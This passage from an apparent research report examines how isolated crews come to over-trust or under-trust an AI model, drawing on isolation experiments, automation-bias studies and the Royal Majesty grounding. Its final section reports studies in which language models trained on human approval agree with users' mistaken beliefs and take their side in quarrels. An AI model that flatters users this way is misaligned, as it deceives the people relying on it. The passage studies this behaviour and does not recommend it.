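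Logs could help distinguish these possibilities. If the assistant is replacing the ground, the crew's questions to it should rise as their questions to the ground fall. If the crew resists the assistant because they see it as the ground's instrument, both should fall, but both would also fall if the crew became more skilled. To tell resistance from skill, planners would have to look at faults the crew has no practice with, and see whether people still ask the assistant and how they treat its answers.

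### Poor sleep and monotony

Fatigue varied widely among the Mars-500 crew. The men slept 7.4 hours a day on average, but one averaged 6.5 and his insomnia got worse during the mission. Every week the men took a three-minute test in which they pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared. This man accounted for 64 percent of the crew's lapses and 48 percent of its false starts, when an equal share would have been 17 percent. (Basner and colleagues call these errors of omission and commission, but the test didn't involve advice from an automated system.) The crew's average vigilance stayed high, but that matters less to a mission planner than the alertness of whoever is on watch when the assistant is wrong.

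One other man lived on a day of about 25 hours, and another split his sleep between the night and a daytime nap. For a fifth of the mission, one or both of them were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others slept. A rule that two particular people must agree before the crew acts on the assistant's advice could therefore mean waking one of them, and a tired crew might prefer to skip the second opinion.

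The crew's ratings of workload fell from 43 out of 100 in the first quarter of the mission to between 30 and 34 afterwards. Basner and colleagues saw a need for ways to cope with monotony and boredom. Boredom may not reduce checking, since bored people have time to check and may welcome something to do. In an experiment for the US Army, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*) put 176 randomly chosen volunteers alone in dark, quiet cubicles for up to four days, while an equal number lived almost normally nearby. The isolated men were better than the others at a listening task that required sustained attention.

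However, the isolated men did worse on complex mental tasks. A crew in a monotonous habitat might likewise notice an alarm quickly but be less able to judge whether the assistant's explanation makes sense. Four days alone in the dark are a poor model of a year in a lit habitat with company, so this is only a possibility to test.

Antarctic winters are closer to a crew's situation. The University of Manchester's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of 'psychological hibernation', study finds* reports on how station staff cope with darkness and confinement. Active coping, such as problem solving, and passive coping, such as denial, both declined, leaving people indifferent and emotionally flat. The researchers had expected passive coping to replace active coping. ScienceAlert's *How Scientists in Antarctica Enter an Extreme State of Psychological Hibernation* quotes them as saying that the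 result is consistent with the "Antarctic stare", in which attention drifts and people become less aware of their situation. This is an interpretation of how people coped, so it is weaker evidence than a test of their attention.

If checking takes effort, a tired or indifferent person may accept the assistant's advice without trusting it any more than before. A log of checks might show this change, which a questionnaire would miss. Isolation can also make people less tolerant of interruptions. Myers and colleagues played an unpleasant noise that the men could silence for a few seconds at a time by pulling a lever. Twenty minutes later, 70 percent of the isolated men were still silencing it, against 23 percent of the others. Crews might also silence an assistant that issues frequent reminders, and would then miss its real warnings. No one has tested whether tired members of an isolated crew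 check an AI's advice less or silence the AI more.

### Agreement and the cost of dissent

A close crew may work well together and still make worse judgements if nobody wants to be the one who disagrees. In *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements Due to Inadequate Cooperation, Coordination*, Landon, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) say that no reliable data exist to quantify how team characteristics affect outcomes in spaceflight. The evidence comes from simulations, often with a single crew.

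In SIRIUS-19, a measure of how many crewmates people would choose to work with rose from 0.56 to 0.67 in the first five weeks and stayed there. The same measure for leisure fell from 0.78 to 0.56 after the landing, which had split the crew in two. Crew members also began to describe each other as more like themselves and to communicate with the ground in more similar ways. Supolkina and colleagues mention groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree overrides its judgement, as a danger of detachment. But they did not test whether the six had begun to make the same mistakes, and people who communicate in similar ways may still think differently.

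Speaking up may get harder with time. Bell and colleagues compared crews who spent 45 days in HERA with a crew of six who spent 240 days in the Moscow facility. During the longer mission, psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up or admit a mistake without punishment, kept declining, as did the emotional support members felt they received. This was only one crew, and the researchers had kept its members awake for 36 hours on three occasions, so they cannot say how much of the decline came from time alone. Still, someone who has to live with the same people for eight months has an obvious reason not to challenge a doubtful diagnosis.

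Ground teams can also misread a crew's silence. In SIRIUS-19, only the less anxious crew members made requests or criticisms in the messages that Supolkina and colleagues analysed. With six people this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that crew members who don't complain about an assistant are satisfied with it. In Mars-500, the man who reported the most distress and conflict had also scored lowest on a test of the desire to make a good impression. His crewmates may have had fewer problems, or they may have been less willing to admit them. Trust questionnaires also depend on what crew members are willing to admit.

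Of the experiments here, only the Army's measured conformity directly. After about three days, Myers and colleagues asked each man to match series of rapid tones. Before answering, he heard what he believed were three other soldiers' answers. The voices were recordings, and on six of the 18 problems they all gave the same wrong answer. On those six, the 39 isolated men and 40 controls went along with the wrong answer about 30 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. They made errors on about 3 percent of the other problems.

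Isolation was associated with more conformity in one subgroup, men who had made mistakes on an earlier practice test and scored lower on the Army's intelligence measure. Men who had made no practice errors conformed less, whether isolated or not. This suggests training people well enough to trust their own diagnosis. However, 19 of the 58 men who started isolation dropped out before the test, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. The men also didn't have to live with the people they contradicted, so the experiment leaves out the main drawback of dissent in a crew.

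An assistant could make dissent easier. A junior member who doubts the commander's diagnosis can ask it privately and then present its answer as a reason to look again. Its answer could also support the majority, and a hesitant person may find it harder to resist three crewmates and a machine than three crewmates alone. If the crew has already decided that the assistant is useless, whoever still believes its warning bears the burden of dissenting. In Mars-500, two men were at the centre of most conversation, while a third was not named by anyone as one of his two most frequent contacts, so it would matter a great deal which of them thought the assistant was right.

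### Suggestibility

In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid students to lie in a quiet room wearing frosted goggles and cardboard cuffs. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* links the research to failures of attention among men who watch unchanging radar screens for hours. To test persuasion, the researchers played students recorded lectures after 18 hours, arguing that ghosts and extrasensory perception are real. Myers and colleagues report that isolated students asked to hear the lectures again more often than students in an ordinary room, and that their beliefs shifted more. Most of the students knew little about the subject and had no firm opinion beforehand.

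The Army team ran a similar experiment with 45 isolated men and 64 controls, using a short message that contradicted each man's existing opinion of Turks. The isolated men again asked for more repeats, but their opinions did not shift more than the controls' did. *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change* (Suedfeld, 1963) then used 60 students who were neutral about Turks and were told that the experiment was about memory. Half spent 24 hours in darkness and silence. On a scale from 3 to 21, the isolated students moved an average of 2.5 points towards the message, compared with 0.3 for the controls.

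Suedfeld concluded that isolation affected "concrete" thinkers, whose reasoning was simpler, much more than it affected more abstract thinkers. The gap between isolated students and controls was 2.9 points for the most concrete group and 1.7 for the abstract group, but the test of whether isolation affected the groups differently was not significant. The figures therefore support his conclusion less well than they seem to, and it would be premature to select a crew on this basis.

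The difference between the Army's result and Suedfeld's probably has more to do with resistance. Suedfeld's students had no opinion to defend and less reason to suspect persuasion. Another Army experiment supports this explanation. The men learned word pairs that always matched one nationality with pleasant words and another with unpleasant ones. Among those who did not see the purpose, the isolated men's ratings of the two nationalities differed by 2.7 points in the intended direction, compared with 0.5 for the controls. Isolated men who did see the purpose tended to resist. When the team tested the men again after isolation, the difference between the isolated men and the controls had disappeared.

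Evidence from a real polar winter is much thinner. Barabasz (1981), in *Electroencephalographic Alpha, Skin Conductance and Hypnotic Capability*, tested nine of the ten men at New Zealand's Scott Base before and after their Antarctic winter. He gave them three suggestions, such as that an arm was getting heavy, and measured how strongly they responded. Their average score rose by a statistically significant amount, from 2.83 to 3.22 out of a possible 9. He also reports that six of the nine clearly increased on all three items. These results are hard to reconcile, because if six men had each gained one point on every item, the average would have risen by 2 points unless the other men's scores had fallen sharply.

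The short test correlated only weakly with a fuller test of hypnotisability (r = 0.37), and Barabasz describes no comparison group for the Antarctic study, so the men may have responded more because the second test was familiar. In his better-controlled laboratory experiment, ten people became markedly more hypnotisable after a few hours of sensory deprivation and remained so 10 to 14 days later, while ten others who only repeated the tests did not. But responding to a suggestion about one's arm is very different from believing a wrong diagnosis of an air cleaner.

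If any of this carries over to a crew with an assistant, the danger should be greatest when people have no view of their own and don't feel anyone is trying to persuade them. An assistant explaining a new fault in a calm, factual tone could easily meet both conditions. The same experiments also suggest that a crew may start rejecting good advice along with bad if it suspects ground control of using the assistant to steer its decisions, much as the isolated soldiers resisted once they saw what the experimenters were doing.

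## How a crew comes to rely too much or too little

A crew can misjudge its assistant without being tired, bored or far from home. Students did so in experiments that lasted about an hour, as did the well-rested officers of a cruise ship on the last night of a week's voyage. Most of the evidence on how people come to rely on a machine too much or too little comes from settings like these. None of the experiments below used an isolated crew, so applying their results to four people in a habitat is an inference.

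### How checking stops

Relying too much usually starts with good experience. Suppose an assistant gets one reading in 100 wrong, and a crew member compares every reading with a hand-held meter. The first 50 checks have a 61 percent chance of finding no errors. Each of those checks took time and turned out to be unnecessary. So the crew member starts checking every other reading, then only the ones that look odd, and eventually waits for the assistant to flag the odd ones. By then, the lack of a warning has become their main evidence that all is well, and nobody on board will notice a fault that the assistant misses.

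Researchers use the term complacency when people monitor a system too little because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is a broader habit, which *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) describes as using automation as a mental shortcut instead of actively seeking and processing information. Complacency mostly leads to omission errors. Automation bias also leads to commission errors, because someone who treats the assistant's advice as the answer has no reason to check the gas meter, or to take its reading seriously if it contradicts the advice.

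Under the checking rule described earlier, it often makes sense to check a good assistant less. This becomes complacency when people cut back further than the assistant's record and the stakes justify. Crews have trouble noticing when they have done this, because a month without problems looks the same whether they have cut back too far or by the right amount.

### Skitka's experiments

In the first of two experiments, Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have caught. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges for readings in the red, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce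 six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map on the screen were always right.

The table shows how many events each group handled correctly. The report does not give a separate figure for the unaided group on the six events with wrong instructions, but their total implies that they got essentially all of them right.

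| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People who had the aid got five more events right overall. But on the 12 events where it failed, they would have done far better without it. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for people without the aid, and followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

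The aid added about 11.2 correct responses on ordinary events and took away about 6.2 on the events it got wrong. It therefore does more harm than good if a mistake on an event it gets wrong is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event. That may well be true on a long mission, because an assistant is most likely to fail on unusual faults, and those include some of the most dangerous. Even if all mistakes were equally harmful, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it failed on about one event in five, assuming that people kept following it as they did here.

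The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. They estimated that it announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its instructions were right, but the true figure was 94 percent for both. Correcting their estimates would not have helped, because someone who knows that 6 percent of the instructions are wrong still has to check the gauge to find out which ones. Hardly anyone checked every time. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all of them.

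Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66) and missed more events that it did not announce (r = 0.44). Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. According to one passage in Skitka's report, the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the same report suggest the opposite. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have reported off-loading responsibility because they had noticed how much they left the gauges to the aid.

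The participants were students with nothing at stake, which might exaggerate the problem. The experiment could also understate it, because the aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes and so constantly reminded its users to be careful. A crew whose assistant fails once a month would have almost no such reminders.

A second crew member may not catch what the first misses. In the second experiment, pairs did no better than individuals at noticing unannounced events or rejecting wrong instructions. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the controls, while the co-pilot watched for the same events and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

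If two people each miss 31 percent of events independently, both will miss only about 10 percent, or 0.57 events out of six. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected such an improvement, though it could have missed one of less than about one event in six. The pairs were therefore not working as two independent observers. One possible reason is social loafing, in which people make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites earlier research in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. The co-pilots may also have been busy with their sums, but the second person in a habitat will usually be busy too.

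Skitka also varied what people learned beforehand. People told they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told they must check followed 3.31. A third group, whose training described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed significantly fewer than either other group, but still 2.59, or 43 percent. Showing the word "Verify" next to every instruction had no effect. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events, and Skitka et al. report the same pattern in the published article. This makes sense, because an unannounced event, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people no occasion to remember their training.

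Mosier et al. (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, found the same bias in professional, airline-style crews tested in a cockpit setting. Neither training nor display prompts had any effect. The crews also had "phantom memories" of a false engine fire, in which pilots who had seen only the warning remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. A crew member who sincerely reports that the gas meter also read high may therefore be wrong, so the meter's log is better evidence for anyone reviewing the crew's decision.

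### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official American investigation, describes what followed. Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and ignores wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The autopilot's software did not check for this change, and the map at the console continued to show the ship on its planned track.

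Wind and sea pushed the ship off that track by only about half a nautical mile an hour. At 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal ten miles from Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The error had lasted more than 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours that Lee and See give. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

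The officers still did some checking. They had several sources of information about their position, but they used the ones that depended on the GPS receiver and neglected the independent ones.

| Evidence | Independent of the GPS receiver? | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions plotted on a paper chart | No, they copied the coordinates from the receiver | Found that the chart agreed with the map display |
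| The autopilot's position alarm | No, the two positions it compared came from the same speed and heading data | Relied on it to warn them of GPS problems |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land | Yes | Treated it mainly as a backup |
| A radar target at about 18:45 | Yes | Took it for the buoy they expected, without seeing it |
| The next buoy, which never appeared | Yes | Told the master that they had seen it |
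| Lookouts' reports of unexpected lights, then of blue and white water ahead | Yes | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| The depth alarm | Yes | Left it at a setting that made it useless |

The position alarm is the clearest example of a check that was not independent. It was meant to sound when the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both devices calculated position the same way from the same data, so their estimates stayed almost identical while the ship drifted away from the estimated positions.

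The officers had reasons to rely on that alarm. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and during earlier problems the radar map had jumped about and the alarm had sounded, so they had learned to expect a GPS failure to be obvious. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion because the officers watched only for the alarm, which was the backup, and not for the letters on the receiver, which were the primary sign of trouble. If an assistant's early mistakes are all absurd, an isolated crew could likewise learn to expect obvious errors and be badly prepared for a plausible one.

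Some officers said they had compared the GPS with Loran-C. The chief officer testified that the two positions were about a mile apart at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day. But if the ship drifted at a steady rate, the gap should by then have been about 14 miles, and Loran-C gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two, which seems right. A written log of both positions would have shown whether the officers compared them, and would probably have prevented the accident.

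The errors then passed from one person to the next. The chief officer could not see the first buoy because of glare from the setting sun, but the radar target was at the distance and bearing he expected, so he reported that the ship had passed it. The target was probably a different buoy that marked a wreck. He did not mention his uncertainty to the master or the second officer, who took over at 20:00. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it.

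Several times that evening, the master had asked whether anyone had seen the buoys, which would have been an independent check on the display. The second officer reported the GPS position as if it were a sighting. A commander who asks "Did you check the valve?" could be misled in the same way by a crewmate who has checked only the assistant's report. The question "What did you see, and with which instrument?" is harder to answer from the display.

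The accident happened in clear weather, and neither tiredness nor inexperience at sea explains it. The second officer had slept for about seven hours and then napped for two. The master had been sailing for 32 years and the chief officer for 24, but none of the officers had served on a ship with such an integrated bridge before. The manufacturer of the autopilot had warned in its manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the system.

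Listed together, the missed clues make the officers look more careless than they may have felt, because each clue came separately and several had an innocent explanation at the time. But by about 20:30, lookouts were reporting lights to the second officer that did not belong on his route, and later a buoy he expected was not there. Switching his radar from a range of six miles to twelve would have shown him Nantucket. The NTSB describes the officers as "sailing the map display", and a crew that manages its habitat from an assistant's summary could rely on that summary in much the same way.

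### False alarms and early failures

The ship's depth alarm failed for a reason that has more to do with distrust. The officers normally set it to sound when there were less than three metres of water under the keel. They set it to zero in harbour, where it would otherwise have sounded constantly, and on this voyage it was still at zero. At the proper setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. It is reasonable to turn down an alarm that is always wrong in harbour, but people may forget to turn it back up when they leave.

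A habitat crew will not come to rely on an assistant that constantly gives false alarms. In the earlier example of a rare fault, only 4.5 percent of alarms were real. With one reading every five minutes, that detector would give about six alarms a day, and the crew would soon learn, correctly, that the next one was probably false. Ignoring it could still kill them. The same detector would deserve a great deal of trust when it stayed silent, because it would miss a fault in only about one of every 20,000 readings without an alarm. A crew that trusted the detector's alarms and its silence equally would be wrong about one of them.

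An early mistake can also do lasting damage because a crew that stops consulting the assistant gets no further evidence of its accuracy. Suppose an assistant diagnoses new faults correctly 90 percent of the time and the crew, working alone, would manage 45 percent. One crew in ten will see the assistant get its first fault wrong. If that crew began with a uniform prior, its estimate of the assistant's accuracy would fall from 50 percent to 33 percent. That is below the crew's own 45 percent, so it could reasonably decide to do without the assistant. If it kept asking and saw nine correct diagnoses in a row, its estimate would rise to 83 percent. If it stops asking, its estimate stays at 33 percent for the rest of the mission.

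Crews notice overtrust more easily than undertrust, because relying on a bad assistant eventually leads to a failed repair. A crew that ignores a good assistant may lose just as much, but it won't find out unless someone keeps a record of the advice nobody followed.

Isolation should make this worse, since a first impression may last for weeks before the next new fault. If the crew has seen many of the assistant's answers before departure, they can weigh its first failure in space against those earlier cases.

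A failure in one function may also affect trust in the others. Researchers disagree about whether people judge several agents as one system or judge each separately. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated one agent in the presence of another. More participants shifted their two ratings closer together than shifted them further apart. This somewhat supports the earlier concern that when an assistant mishears people, they will also trust its diagnoses less.

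### Experience and expertise

*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* summarises experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues which suggest that experience with a good assistant does not by itself correct undertrust. People who had never used a particular automated aid tended to assume that it was trustworthy. After some experience with it, they tended to stop relying on it, even when it performed better than they did. This disuse disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own, although the feedback did not reveal the aid's individual decisions.

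The comparison between the aid's performance and the person's own seems to be what mattered. Someone who watches an aid make mistakes learns that it is imperfect, but they need to know whether they would do better. Suppose an assistant diagnoses 90 of 100 faults correctly, the crew alone would diagnose 80, and their errors are independent. The assistant will be wrong on eight faults that the crew would have diagnosed correctly, and right on 18 that the crew would have got wrong. The crew will remember most of the eight, because they had the right answer and saw the assistant give a different one. They will notice the 18 only if they committed to an answer first and later found out that it was wrong. If they remember all eight but notice only six of the 18, they will conclude that they are better than the assistant.

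An isolated crew would have to produce this feedback itself or wait for the ground to do it. The crew would need the same records of first answers and confirmed causes that the measures of reliance described earlier require. With only a dozen faults a year, one unlucky month could make either the crew or the assistant look incompetent.

Confidence in one's own expertise has a similar effect, because people judge the assistant against what they think they can do themselves. Under the rule for accepting advice described earlier, with the same values for effort and mistakes, a flight engineer who would be right half the time on her own should accept advice that is at least 45 percent likely to be right. If she believes she would be right 80 percent of the time, she will want at least 75 percent, so she will reject an assistant that is right 65 percent of the time and do worse without it. She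 may have been right 80 percent of the time on the equipment she trained with, and not noticed how much a year of repairs has changed it.

But experts do not always resist machines. The *Royal Majesty's* officers and the professional aircrews both relied on automation too much, and HERA's professionals did not clearly trust Daphne-AT less than the students did. Expertise probably makes people more sceptical when they already have an answer and the machine gives a different one. When the machine gives its answer first, or the expert is busy with something else, they may accept it much as a student would. If so, the same engineer could trust the assistant too little about her own equipment and too much about the medical officer's.

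### How distrust spreads

People also form opinions of an assistant by listening to each other. The National Academies noted in 2022 that their model of trust between two agents did not cover groups of three or more, or how distrust might spread through a network. Researchers have since begun to study this.

In a 2026 laboratory experiment by Duan et al., 40 people flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Each session linked two teams, each made up of two humans and an AI. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. People's opinions of the AI developed through working with it within a team, while word of mouth mattered more between teams. People also tended to favour their own team when deciding whose opinion to believe. The 40 participants made up only about ten independent groups, so the experiment is better evidence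 that distrust spreads more easily than of how large the difference is.

People also tend to be influenced more by teammates they trust. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment with people who had work experience and an observational study in which people interacted with an AI that had a physical body. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own, but the link disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team with an AI, and found that a trusted teammate can speed the spread of either trust or distrust.

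Following a respected colleague's opinion of the assistant is often sensible, especially if she has used it more than anyone else. But her opinion adds no evidence if everyone already knows the events it is based on. The crew in the earlier example has seen nine correct diagnoses and one wrong one, and so estimates the assistant's accuracy at 83 percent. If one member hears about the failure from each of the other three and counts it as three failures, his estimate falls to 71 percent. He is less likely to overcount the successes, because people rarely talk about routine correct diagnoses. This may be part of why distrust spreads more easily than trust, though Duan et al. did not test this explanation.

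Team members' opinions of an automated system do not always converge. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee point out that the studies that found convergence typically lasted only hours or days. They built a computer simulation in which team members take turns using an automated system and talk to each other about it. The members' trust did not settle at similar levels, which Renata and Lee say is consistent with data from human participants. Small early differences could lead to very different outcomes, both within and between teams. The simulation was meant partly to inform deep-space missions, but nobody has checked it against a year-long mission.

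These findings are compatible, because people can influence each other strongly and still trust the assistant to different degrees if they listen to some crewmates more than others or have different experiences with the assistant. For example, if two crew members have fallen out with the commander, the commander's enthusiasm for the assistant might persuade a third member but not those two.

### Four people and no newcomers

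No study has followed the spread of trust through an isolated crew, so this paragraph is inference. The main danger for a crew of four seems to be that everyone stops doing the same thing at once. Suppose each member has an even chance of giving up on the assistant after an embarrassing failure. If they decide independently, the chance that all four give up is only 6 percent, and anyone who keeps using it will collect evidence that could change the others' minds. If three of them copy the fourth, the chance rises to 50 percent. The same arithmetic applies to overtrust. If each member has an even chance of continuing to check the gas meter, the chance that at least one does is 94 percent when they decide independently, but 50 percent when three copy the fourth.

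An isolated crew has no newcomers to try the assistant again or ask why nobody checks it, so disagreement within the crew about how far to trust it may be worth preserving. If one member still uses the assistant and another still checks it, the crew gets the evidence it needs from both use and checking, even if the two members annoy each other.

When a crew is split over whether to trust the assistant, whether it follows a warning could depend on who is on watch. The split is also unstable in a group this small, because the one person who still consults the assistant has to defend it to three crewmates every time it is wrong. As the months pass, that person may find it easier to stop asking.

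Mission control could offer an outside view, but it may have little influence. Duan et al. found that people gave more credit to their own team, and crews on long simulated missions drifted away from mission control. If engineers on Earth report that they have fixed the fault behind a bad diagnosis, the crew may give more weight to the flight engineer's remark that she wouldn't rely on the AI. Results that the crew can reproduce on its own equipment should be more convincing than reassurance.

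At a polar station, newcomers usually arrive as a whole new crew, after a handover from the old one. Since distrust passed between teams by word of mouth in the experiment, the new crew could inherit a low opinion of an assistant that its predecessors stopped using months earlier, perhaps before an update fixed the original problem. If the handover says only that nobody uses the assistant, the new crew probably won't use it that winter either. A list of what it got right and wrong, with dates and software versions, would give them something to test.

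## How the assistant's behaviour changes judgement and deference

Two equally accurate assistants can leave a crew with quite different beliefs if one agrees readily and the other argues, or if one sounds sure of everything and the other hedges. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured such effects, but none used an isolated crew. Participants mostly talked to a chatbot for a few minutes about a choice, a puzzle or a personal problem.

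### Why assistants agree too much

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to produce answers that people like. In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly and the assistant will learn to agree.

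Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes an assistant more sycophantic. They study cases where the user has revealed a wrong belief and the model, before the second stage, would sometimes agree and sometimes correct the user. Light training makes the model agree more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. This change is small if the model already nearly always agreed or nearly always corrected the user. With heavier training, a few answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average.

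That last condition matters a lot for a crew. If the training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.7, a model that used to accept a certain wrong diagnosis 1 percent of the time would accept it a little under 3 percent of the time, but one that used to accept it 30 percent of the time would accept it 54 percent of the time. The training therefore does the most harm where the model has no firm answer of its own. In a habitat, that probably means new faults, where the crew most needs an honest objection.

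Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the team picked the best-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Training on human approval therefore does not always produce flattery, and it favoured the correction on most of these questions.

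Other evidence about training is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which preference training increased sycophancy, while greater size and training in reasoning reduced it. The same paper criticises the usual test, which counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, because it doesn't show whether the objection had a large effect or the model had little confidence in its first answer. Planners would learn more by giving a candidate assistant wrong diagnoses, stated with varying conviction, than by reading the developer's description of its training.

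### What agreement does to certainty

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now old, so the rate could differ for an assistant that a crew would take today.

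The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, participants whose AI endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, half of those with the agreeable AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

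People also rated the answers of the AI that agreed with them as higher in quality, rated its capability 6 to 8 percent higher, and said they were more likely to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a strongly sycophantic assistant 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66. A crew's high opinion of its assistant may therefore partly reflect how often it has agreed with them.

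The experiment by Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed with one that disapproved, so it cannot show whether an agreeable assistant is worse than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested that directly in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest, what to forecast or how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

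The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not leave people further apart than having no chatbot.

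Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn from slanted advice because they expect the slant and allow for it. Someone who knows an assistant is always encouraging can ignore the encouragement and still use the facts it mentions. Frequent AI users converged more, which fits this explanation. A crew might learn its assistant's habits this way over several months, but an update could then change those habits and make the crew's allowance wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. A crew that received such an update without warning would give the model's praise too much weight.

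These experiments also gave conflicting results about what people like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. People may want about as much agreement as current models provide. If so, developers have little reason to make assistants either more or less flattering.

### Two crew members, one assistant

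Suppose the flight engineer and the medical officer quarrel over who left a filter out of the air cleaner, and each privately tells the assistant their own version of events. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises an earlier test of 11 models, in which models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases. If that rate applied here, the assistant would support both crew members in about half of such quarrels.

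Each might then tell the other two crew members that the assistant had agreed with their side of the dispute. At home, a friend who knows both people might notice that they were both claiming its agreement. In a crew of four, only the other two can compare the answers without a long delay, and they may already have taken sides.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which both parties to a quarrel use the same assistant, and the evidence from studies in which only one party does is less clear than it first appears. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, the sycophantic group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no worse at seeing the other side.

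The choice of comparison may explain the difference. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants who did not get endorsement got disapproval, which may have made them more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral answers as support, so the effects of a neutral AI and a sycophantic one would be hard to tell apart. Either way, a neutral assistant may do little to end a quarrel unless somebody, human or machine, puts the absent person's case.

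The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found seems more likely to carry over to technical disputes than to personal ones, because their chatbot could supply facts that people had missed. If two crew members disagree about a valve, the assistant can point to readings that neither has considered, but in a personal quarrel it often has only the user's account.

### Confident wording

People can feel more certain after talking to an AI without learning anything from it. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic AI higher for confidence and clarity about what to do next, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. The two AIs differed in how much they agreed, not in how sure they sounded, so this is only indirect evidence about tone.

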